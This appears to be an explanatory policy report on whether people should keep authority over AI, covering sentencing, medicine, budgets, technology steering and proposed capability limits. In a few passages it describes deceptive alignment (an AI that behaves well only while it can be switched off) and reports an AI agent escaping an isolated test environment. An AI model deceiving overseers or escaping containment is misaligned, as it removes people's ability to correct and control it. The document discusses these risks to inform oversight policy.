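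The calculation assumes that people notice bad government within a year and can still act on it. They may not notice if the AI controls the information they receive. They may also have forgotten how to run a tax office or a power grid, in which case taking back control could be worse than leaving the AI in charge. So a country that wants this protection has to keep some people trained and some systems independent of the AI, and the table doesn't include the cost of doing so.

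The off-switch game described earlier supports a similar conclusion, since a machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them stop it. Amodei accepts a version of this for AI research. He wrote that Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously, though he did not say exactly where the limit should be.

### If the machine had no flaws

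Some of these reasons would disappear if AI were good enough. In the table, we assume an AI that correctly predicts every effect of its decisions and faithfully pursues whatever goal people give it.

| Reason for human authority | What would be left of it |
|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Almost all of it, because being right does not confer a right to rule |
| Understanding and taking part | Taking part, and also understanding unless the AI could explain itself to people |
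| Accountability | Someone would still owe people reasons, but there would be no blunders to punish |
| Personal autonomy | All of it, for decisions that are a person's own |
| Disagreement about values | All of it, because someone still has to choose the goal |
| Correcting mistakes | Only the ability to change the goal when people change their minds |

Accountability and correction are therefore the reasons for human authority that depend most on AI being flawed. They are also the most urgent reasons today, because existing AI is flawed. The Pope's address and most oversight laws rely heavily on them. People who defend human authority only on these grounds can expect their case to weaken as AI improves.

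However, people could safely drop these reasons only if they knew the AI was flawless. Alexander's proposal applies only once people are satisfied that the AI is fully aligned, and Teslo doubts that they ever could be. An AI that behaves perfectly while people can switch it off might behave differently once they can't. No test before handover could fully rule this out, because people would still have control during the test.

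People also change their minds, which matters even if the AI never does anything wrong. In 1950 most Western countries treated homosexuality as a crime. An AI that had enforced the public's values of that year would have made no mistakes by its own standard, but it would have been a terrible ruler by 2000. An AI could update its goal as opinion changed, but then people would still be deciding what it should aim for.

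### A dose, a sentence and a budget

Warfarin prevents blood clots. Too little can allow a stroke, and too much can cause dangerous bleeding, so doctors adjust the dose to keep a blood test result within a target range. Suppose a program keeps patients in that range 75 per cent of the time and doctors manage 60 per cent. Nearly everyone agrees on the goal, the result is visible within days, and a doctor can correct a bad dose. The case for letting the program choose the dose is therefore very strong, and a hospital that insisted on human judgement would be harming its patients for little benefit.

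Some authority should stay with people even here. The patient decides whether to take warfarin at all, because she may fear a stroke more than bleeding or the reverse. The hospital should monitor results, answer for mistakes and be able to withdraw the program. This arguably satisfies the Pope's demand for human oversight of decisions about life, as long as oversight does not require a person to approve every dose.

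Prison sentences are a harder case because people disagree about their purpose. A judge may want to punish the offender as much as he deserves, deter others, protect the public or help him reform. A program can predict whether he will reoffend, but that prediction is directly relevant to only some of these aims.

Even the prediction can involve a choice between values. Suppose a program assesses 100 people from each of two groups. In both groups, 80 per cent of those it labels high-risk reoffend, compared with 20 per cent of those it labels low-risk.

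| Group | Labelled high-risk | Of these, reoffend | Labelled low-risk | Of these, reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 8 | 90 | 18 |

Of the 50 people in group A who do not reoffend, the program wrongly labels 10 as high-risk, or 20 per cent. In group B, it wrongly labels 2 of 74, or about 3 per cent. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved in 2016 that if groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect risk score can be equally fair in both of these ways. Someone has to choose which kind of fairness matters more, and measuring the program's accuracy does not settle that choice.

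A perfect predictor would never label anyone wrongly, but a court that relied on it would be locking people up for crimes they had not yet committed. Whether that is ever just is a question about values, and it becomes more pressing as predictions improve.

The best argument for giving AI more power over criminal sentencing is that human judges are inconsistent. In an American study from 1974, 50 judges considered the same cases, and their sentences for one heroin dealer ranged from one year to ten. A program would at least give him the same sentence in any courtroom. But a legislature could get much of this consistency by setting the aims and ranges itself, letting a program propose a sentence within them, and requiring a judge to explain any departure.

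The offender also needs to be able to challenge the reasons for the sentence. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on the case of Eric Loomis, whose judge had seen a risk score from a program called COMPAS. Loomis could not examine how the program calculated the score because the company that made it treated the method as a trade secret. The court allowed judges to consider such scores, with warnings about their limits, but not to let them determine the sentence. The secrecy would be a problem even if the score was right, because a person who loses years of freedom deserves to know why.

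People's claim to keep authority is strongest for a national budget, which affects everyone, involves nearly every disagreement a country has about values, and may have effects that take decades to appear. An AI could still do much of the work, such as forecasting tax revenue, estimating what each proposal would achieve, and finding cheaper ways to reach the same goals. Parliament would then choose between plans, knowing much more about their likely effects.

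If parliament keeps that choice, its members may reject a plan that is better by everyone's standards because a lobbyist persuaded them or they did not understand the forecast. If they ignored a clear warning of famine, Brennan's complaint about incompetent government would be hard to answer. A country could reduce this risk by publishing the AI's forecasts and making ministers explain why they departed from them, and courts could enforce a few basic rights that no budget may violate. The next parliament could also undo a bad budget, which it could not do after handing its authority to the AI.

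If a parliament received a 3,000-page budget from an AI on Monday and approved it on Tuesday, its members would have formal authority over the budget but little real authority over what was in it. To keep real authority, they would need time to review the budget, advisers who did not depend on the same AI, and a workable alternative if they voted no.

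## Choosing the direction of technology

A parliament that controls the budget can use some of it to influence the kind of AI that companies build. Deliberately influencing which technologies get developed is called *steering*. Supporters believe that AI can either replace workers or extend what they can do, and that companies left to themselves will build too much AI that replaces them. If they are right, how much people still contribute in 2040 will depend partly on what companies and governments choose to develop now.

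### The Turing trap

In 1950 Alan Turing suggested judging a machine's intelligence by whether it could pass for a person in written conversation. In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that AI developers concentrate too much on imitating people. The better a machine imitates a worker, the more easily an employer can replace the worker. Workers then lose bargaining power, and wealth and political power go to whoever controls the machines. Everyone else is trapped because they have nothing left to bargain with, even if they live comfortably on government payments.

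Brynjolfsson also thinks AI that imitates people creates less value than AI that extends what they can do. In his example, the mythical inventor Daedalus automates every job in ancient Greece, from herding sheep to bleeding the sick. The Greeks have plenty of leisure and nearly free pottery, but no vaccines or telephones. The example works less well for AI that can invent things. Machines that also did the Greeks' research might have discovered vaccines, and the AI agents that proved theorems in 2026 are more like those machines than like ones that only do existing jobs.

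Brynjolfsson gives several reasons why people build too many machines that imitate humans. Researchers like to automate tasks that people already do, because they know the tasks are possible. Managers find it easier to cut labour costs than to find new markets. Governments encourage both by taxing wages more heavily than capital. In 2021 the top US federal tax rate was 37 per cent on wages and 20 per cent on long-term capital gains.

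In *Power and Progress* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson use history to argue for steering technology. In the early decades of Britain's Industrial Revolution, output per worker rose while wages barely moved and working hours got longer. Pay rose strongly only later in the nineteenth century, when railways and other new industries created new kinds of jobs, and workers gained unions and the vote. Acemoglu and Johnson conclude that higher productivity raises wages only if employers need more workers and those workers have enough power to claim a share. But the technology, the unions and the electorate all changed within a few decades, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the rise in pay.

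In *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, Acemoglu (2026) adds that people and AI are too different for it to make sense to build AI that imitates people. People can learn from a few examples and from one another, while AI finds patterns in huge amounts of data. Rather than replace teachers, he would give them a tool that predicts which pupils will have difficulties. He expects AI to be able to take over less than 5 per cent of work completely in the next ten years, which would leave plenty of time to steer the technology. But AI caught up with people quickly in forecasting and mathematics, which suggests there may be much less time.

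In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) propose research to make AI a better partner. Developers usually judge AI agents by their final output, and users often cannot follow how an agent produced it. Unger and Narayanan want "white box" agents that show their sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties, so that a person can step in partway through. They also want agents to respond quickly, because someone who has to wait 20 minutes for every answer is delegating work rather than having a conversation.

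To build white box agents, developers need records of how people work as well as of what they produce. Programmers have published such records for years, but lawyers and doctors mostly have not. Unger and Narayanan imagine a world without open-source software, in which AI learned to produce finished programs that no programmer could read. They think such AI would have replaced programmers instead of amplifying their abilities.

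However, programming is also among the fields where automation has gone furthest. An agent can use records of each step to explain its work to a person, or to learn to do the work alone. Unger and Narayanan note that companies already collect such records to automate work. White box agents would make it easier for people to stay involved, but wouldn't give employers a reason to keep paying those people.

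Developers also do not fully decide how people will use a model. One hospital can use it to advise radiologists, while another uses the same model to replace them. Feng and colleagues pointed out that the same agent can work at any of five levels of autonomy. Efforts to steer AI therefore have to influence the organisations that buy it as well as the companies that build it.

### When a less productive design is better

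In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2020) worked out when a government should prefer that a company develop a design that produces less than the alternative.

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in profit | +100 | +20 |
| Change in wages | −60 | +15 |
| Total | +40 | +35 |

The company compares profits and picks A. A government might care more about wages, because an extra dollar usually matters more to a worker than to a rich shareholder. If it counts a dollar of wages as worth *w* dollars of profit, it prefers B when

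20 + 15*w* > 100 − 60*w*,

which means that *w* is more than about 1.07. The government therefore needs only a slight preference for wages to choose B. If A cut wages by 20 instead of 60, *w* would have to be almost 2.3.

If redistribution were free, the government should choose A and compensate the workers. The owners could give them 75 of the 100 in extra profit. Workers would then be 15 better off, as they would be with B, and the owners would keep 25 instead of 20. Korinek and Stiglitz prove more generally that a government able to redistribute without cost should always choose the most productive technology. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) similarly concludes that taxing the workers whose pay rises because of AI could leave every group of workers better off, if the taxes did not cause anyone to work less.

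In practice, redistribution costs something. If the owners had to give up more than 80 for workers to receive 75, the owners would be better off with B. B is the better choice if delivering a dollar to workers costs more than about $1.07, and many estimates of the cost of taxation are higher than that. Workers may also never receive the compensation. Brynjolfsson recalls that economists recommended free trade on the understanding that the winners would compensate the losers, but the winners gained power and did not do so.

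Korinek and Stiglitz also model how many tasks an economy should automate. If machines do a share *a* of the tasks and workers do the rest, output is

(capital / *a*)^*a* × (labour / (1 − *a*))^(1 − *a*).

Capital owners receive the share *a* of income, and workers receive the rest. The table shows the results with 40 units of capital and 60 of labour.

| Tasks automated | Output | Workers' income | Owners' income |
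|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 30% | 98 | 69 | 29 |
| 20% | 91 | 73 | 18 |
| 10% | 80 | 72 | 8 |

In the model, companies left to themselves automate 40 per cent of tasks, which maximises output. Reducing this to 30 per cent lowers output by about 2 per cent but raises workers' income by 14 per cent. Below about 17 per cent, further cuts also make workers poorer. The model assumes that the amount of capital is fixed, but owners who lost a quarter of their income might invest less or move their money abroad, and workers would then gain less.

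Steering can even increase output if companies use technology to weaken their workers. Suppose a third design adds 50 to profit and cuts wages by 60, because it lets the company replace specialists with people it can easily dismiss. The company gains even though society loses 10. Korinek and Stiglitz find that companies have a reason to adopt such designs when workers have market power.

AI that makes workers more capable does not always raise their pay, as the earlier translator example showed. Korinek and Stiglitz think the same happened to drivers who use ride-sharing apps. The apps help each driver complete more rides, but demand for rides has not grown as much. Whether a technology augments workers is therefore a poor guide to whether it will benefit them, and a government would also have to estimate how much more customers will buy as prices fall.

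In the 2026 version of *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that as technology devalues labour, the benefits of steering first rise and then fall. If almost nobody can earn much from work, protecting jobs is an inefficient way to support people, and a government should concentrate on redistribution. Korinek's INET summary, *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, describes steering as a way to gain time to build institutions that can distribute income when labour is worth less.

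### The argument that automation is inevitable

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that people cannot choose between these kinds of AI for long. They work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. In their view, AI will help workers only while it is too limited to replace them. A person with a vacuum cleaner can clean one room at a time, but a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They predict that companies that use the robots will outcompete those that don't, and that countries that reject full automation will fall behind.

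Barnett and colleagues support this with a broader theory, often called *technological determinism*, that physical limits and economic incentives largely determine which technologies people develop, and in what order. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to produce aluminium in 1886. The Aztecs and the Spanish both built irrigation systems and cities with street grids, despite thousands of years of separation.

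These examples show that an invention often does not depend on one inventor, but not that every society will adopt it. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport. Some historians think this was because they had no suitable animals to pull carts. Drago answers that the Aztecs could have used wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but didn't use them for this either.

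Drago also objects that the Mechanize theory cannot be proved wrong. If people do not develop a technology, the theory's defenders can say that it offered too little advantage or that it is still too early. This is a fair criticism of the broader theory, but the prediction about AI is easier to test because it implies that companies in competitive industries will replace people once AI can do their work better and more cheaply.

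Drago also makes a weaker argument, that if full automation were inevitable, Mechanize would not need to persuade engineers to join it. But even if it were inevitable, each company could still want engineers to help it get there first.

The LessWrong essay *human agency at stake* accepts that automation is inevitable but denies that this is what limits human agency. Even if machines eventually do all the work, people could still influence who owns them and what legal rights everyone has. Barnett and colleagues also accept that governments may be able to delay or regulate a technology. A 20-year delay would make little difference to their long-run prediction but would last about half of a working life.

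### What people have managed to control

The past contains examples for both sides.

| Technology | What people tried | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Printing | Catholic monarchies licensed and censored presses | Protestantism kept growing |
| Industrial machinery | Britain banned exports in the early nineteenth century | Smugglers took the designs abroad |
| Nuclear weapons | Countries agreed treaties and inspections | Nine countries have the weapons |
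| Nuclear power | The United States regulated it heavily | Construction nearly stopped there, but continued in other countries |
| Gases that damage the ozone layer | Governments agreed to phase them out, starting in 1987 | Production has almost ended |
| Strong encryption | The United States restricted exports in the 1990s | Software spread online and the controls collapsed |
| Human cloning | Many governments banned it | Nobody is known to have cloned a person |
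| Solar and wind power | Governments subsidised them before they were competitive | They now compete with fossil fuels on cost |

Barnett and colleagues explain some of the successes well. Americans could give up nuclear power because they had coal and gas, and cloning people would bring few benefits for decades. Nuclear weapons are their main example of a technology with no substitute, and many countries did develop them. But President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Treaties, alliances and inspections probably helped keep the number much lower, so even a technology that gives an enormous military advantage need not spread to every country that could build it.

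Solar and wind power are the best precedent for steering technology, because governments paid companies to improve them until they could compete with fossil fuels, and did not have to ban fossil fuels first. However, wind power is as useful as coal power whenever the wind blows, whereas a doctor with AI can compete with AI alone only if she adds enough to justify her pay. The medical trials described earlier suggest that she often does not. AI that extends people's abilities will be easiest to promote in fields where people still improve the results.

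Drago also thinks the best time to promote it is now, while ordinary people earn enough to buy tools that help them keep up. If many of them lost their jobs first, developers would have fewer customers for those tools.

Governments also find it harder to control a technology that people can easily copy. Anyone who has the file for a trained AI model can copy it, as with encryption software. But training the most advanced models takes huge data centres, which are easier to find and inspect. Governments therefore have a better chance of controlling the development of new models than the use of models that are already public.

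### Taxes, grants and benchmarks

Design A would add 80 more to the company's profit than design B, so a tax of more than 80 on A, or a subsidy of more than 80 for B, would lead the company to choose B. But an official would have to know which design the company was using, and the company could describe a system that replaced most of its staff as an assistant for those who remained.

Equal taxes on labour and capital would avoid this problem. Suppose a worker would cost a company $60,000 before tax, and a machine that does the same job would cost $70,000. If taxes add a third to the cost of the worker and 5 per cent to the cost of the machine, the worker costs $80,000 and the machine $73,500, so the company chooses the machine. With a 15 per cent tax on both, the worker would cost $69,000 and the machine $80,500, so the company would choose the worker. An equal tax would not save a job that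 a machine could do for $30,000, but it would remove the tax incentive to automate when workers are cheaper. Brynjolfsson and Acemoglu both want to correct the current imbalance.

Research grants can improve design B instead of penalising A. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that governments consider the likely effects on workers when deciding which research to fund. Acemoglu would subsidise demonstration projects, which could show companies that worker-friendly AI is profitable. He would also tax digital advertising and create markets where experts could sell high-quality data. However, predicting a project's effect on jobs is difficult, and grants may do little if private companies spend far more on automation.

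Governments can also steer technology through what they buy. A public hospital could require evidence that its doctors do better with a program than without it, and that they can catch its mistakes. This would create a market for good assistants without banning anything. But if the program did better alone than with a doctor, the hospital would be choosing worse care to keep doctors involved, and patients could reasonably object.

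Benchmarks affect what companies build because developers compete for the highest scores. Most benchmarks test AI alone, which can discourage developers from building AI that works well with people. Mozannar and Sontag's work on deferral shows why: the program that works best with an expert may be less accurate by itself. Benchmarks could instead score people and AI together, but these would be slower and more expensive to run because someone would have to recruit and pay participants. The results would also depend on the participants' skill.

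| Instrument | What it can do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on automation | Make replacing people less profitable | Officials have to identify it |
| Equal taxes on labour and capital | Remove an existing advantage for machines | They do little if machines are much cheaper |
| Research funding | Improve tools that extend people's abilities | The same research may help to replace them |
| Procurement | Create demand for AI that works well with people | People may make the results worse |
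| Benchmarks for teams | Reward developers for better partners | Tests with people are slow and expensive |
| Bans | Stop a dangerous use or technology | Someone has to define it and enforce the ban |

### Limits on how capable AI becomes

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far superintelligent AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

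OpenAI wants other companies to accept the same limits so that cautious developers do not fall behind. It said it had suspended work on its strongest models in September because an AI agent had escaped from an isolated test environment, and that the pause had set it back against its competitors. But its proposal did not specify what the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* had already warned that getting all the leading developers to agree would be hard.

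OpenAI suggests measuring *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text. Better models have lower perplexity. Pachocki (2026) argued for the measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and published OpenAI's own figures. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next. If a model gave two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is the square root of 1/16, or 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. The model was about as uncertain as if choosing between four equally likely words.

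Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He shared Anthropic's figures and offered to work on common measures, but warned that perplexity has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Perplexity is measured after a model's first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches the model to solve problems and act as an assistant, so a model could become more capable through later training without any change in this measure.

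In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tested how much progress a limit on perplexity might miss. He compared downloadable models and found that those with the same perplexity still became more capable over time. They improved 52 per cent as fast as the best downloadable models (95 per cent confidence interval, 35 to 75 per cent). If the most advanced private models behaved the same way, the limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Companies might also respond by putting more effort into later training, which would make the limit less effective.

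Even a perfect limit would protect people's control more than their jobs. A model could stay below it and still do most office work. GPT-6 Astra already does research calculations in physics for a few dollars, so a limit near the level of today's models would still allow much more automation. Keeping people useful would require other policies as well.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want the United States to go further. The bill they introduced in September would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). It has not become law. Critics fear it would cover AI that already exists, as Reason's headline suggests. In November, Casar said a narrower ban on AI that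 builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress. It might be easier to pass, but AI already writes much of the code at leading companies, so lawmakers would have to decide how much human involvement is enough.

A public declaration against what it calls a "race to replace" people proposes banning superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it. The declaration also calls for reliable off-switches and independent review of highly autonomous systems before anyone builds them. It would still let people delegate decisions to AI, but it opposes replacing people in most jobs. A ban on superintelligence would not prevent such replacement, because less capable AI can replace many workers.

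### Who would do the choosing?

A few companies now make most of these choices. OpenAI accepts that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but it proposes that AI companies agree on the limits. In an October 2026 essay on 凤凰网, Jiang Yuhao argues that when a few large companies control research, they develop what suits them and neglect the needs of other industries. He suggests open-source software, shared platforms, public support and a role for workers in improving the technology. Open-source models would let more people adapt AI to their own needs, but they would make a capability limit harder to enforce.

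AI researchers have some influence because few people can do their work. Drago cites reports that Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars, then had to raise the offer by half a billion. Researchers who dislike what a company is building can work elsewhere. But nobody elected them, and they will lose some of this influence as AI takes over more research.

Governments have a better claim to choose the direction of AI, since voters can remove them. They already affect it through tax laws written without AI in mind. But a government that worries about falling behind a rival may favour automation even if its citizens do not. It may also listen more to AI companies than to the workers they might replace.

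Workers often know which tools would help them, so Korinek and Stiglitz want unions and works councils to have a say in what employers develop. But these groups do not represent everyone. If a program would halve infections in a hospital but eliminate nursing jobs, the nurses might vote against it even though patients would probably want it. Unger and Narayanan accept that some opposition to automation serves narrow interests at the expense of wider progress.

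The public could also take part in judging AI. Simon (2026), in *Who's in charge here?*, reports that Avijit Ghosh of the AI company Hugging Face warned against letting a fixed group of organisations decide who may evaluate models. Ghosh wants ordinary people to be able to report problems, because they may notice some that experts miss. Such reports would help companies fix existing AI, but people would need a say earlier to influence what companies build.

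Acemoglu's 2026 essay reports that 52 per cent of Americans worry about how AI will affect their jobs. This shows that the issue matters to many voters, but not which policy they want. Someone can worry about taxi drivers' jobs and still take a driverless taxi because it costs less. A more useful poll would describe the choices and their costs. It could ask whether people would accept slightly higher prices for AI that raised wages instead of cutting them, or would prefer the cheaper technology if the government compensated the workers. It could also ask whether they trusted the government to keep paying.
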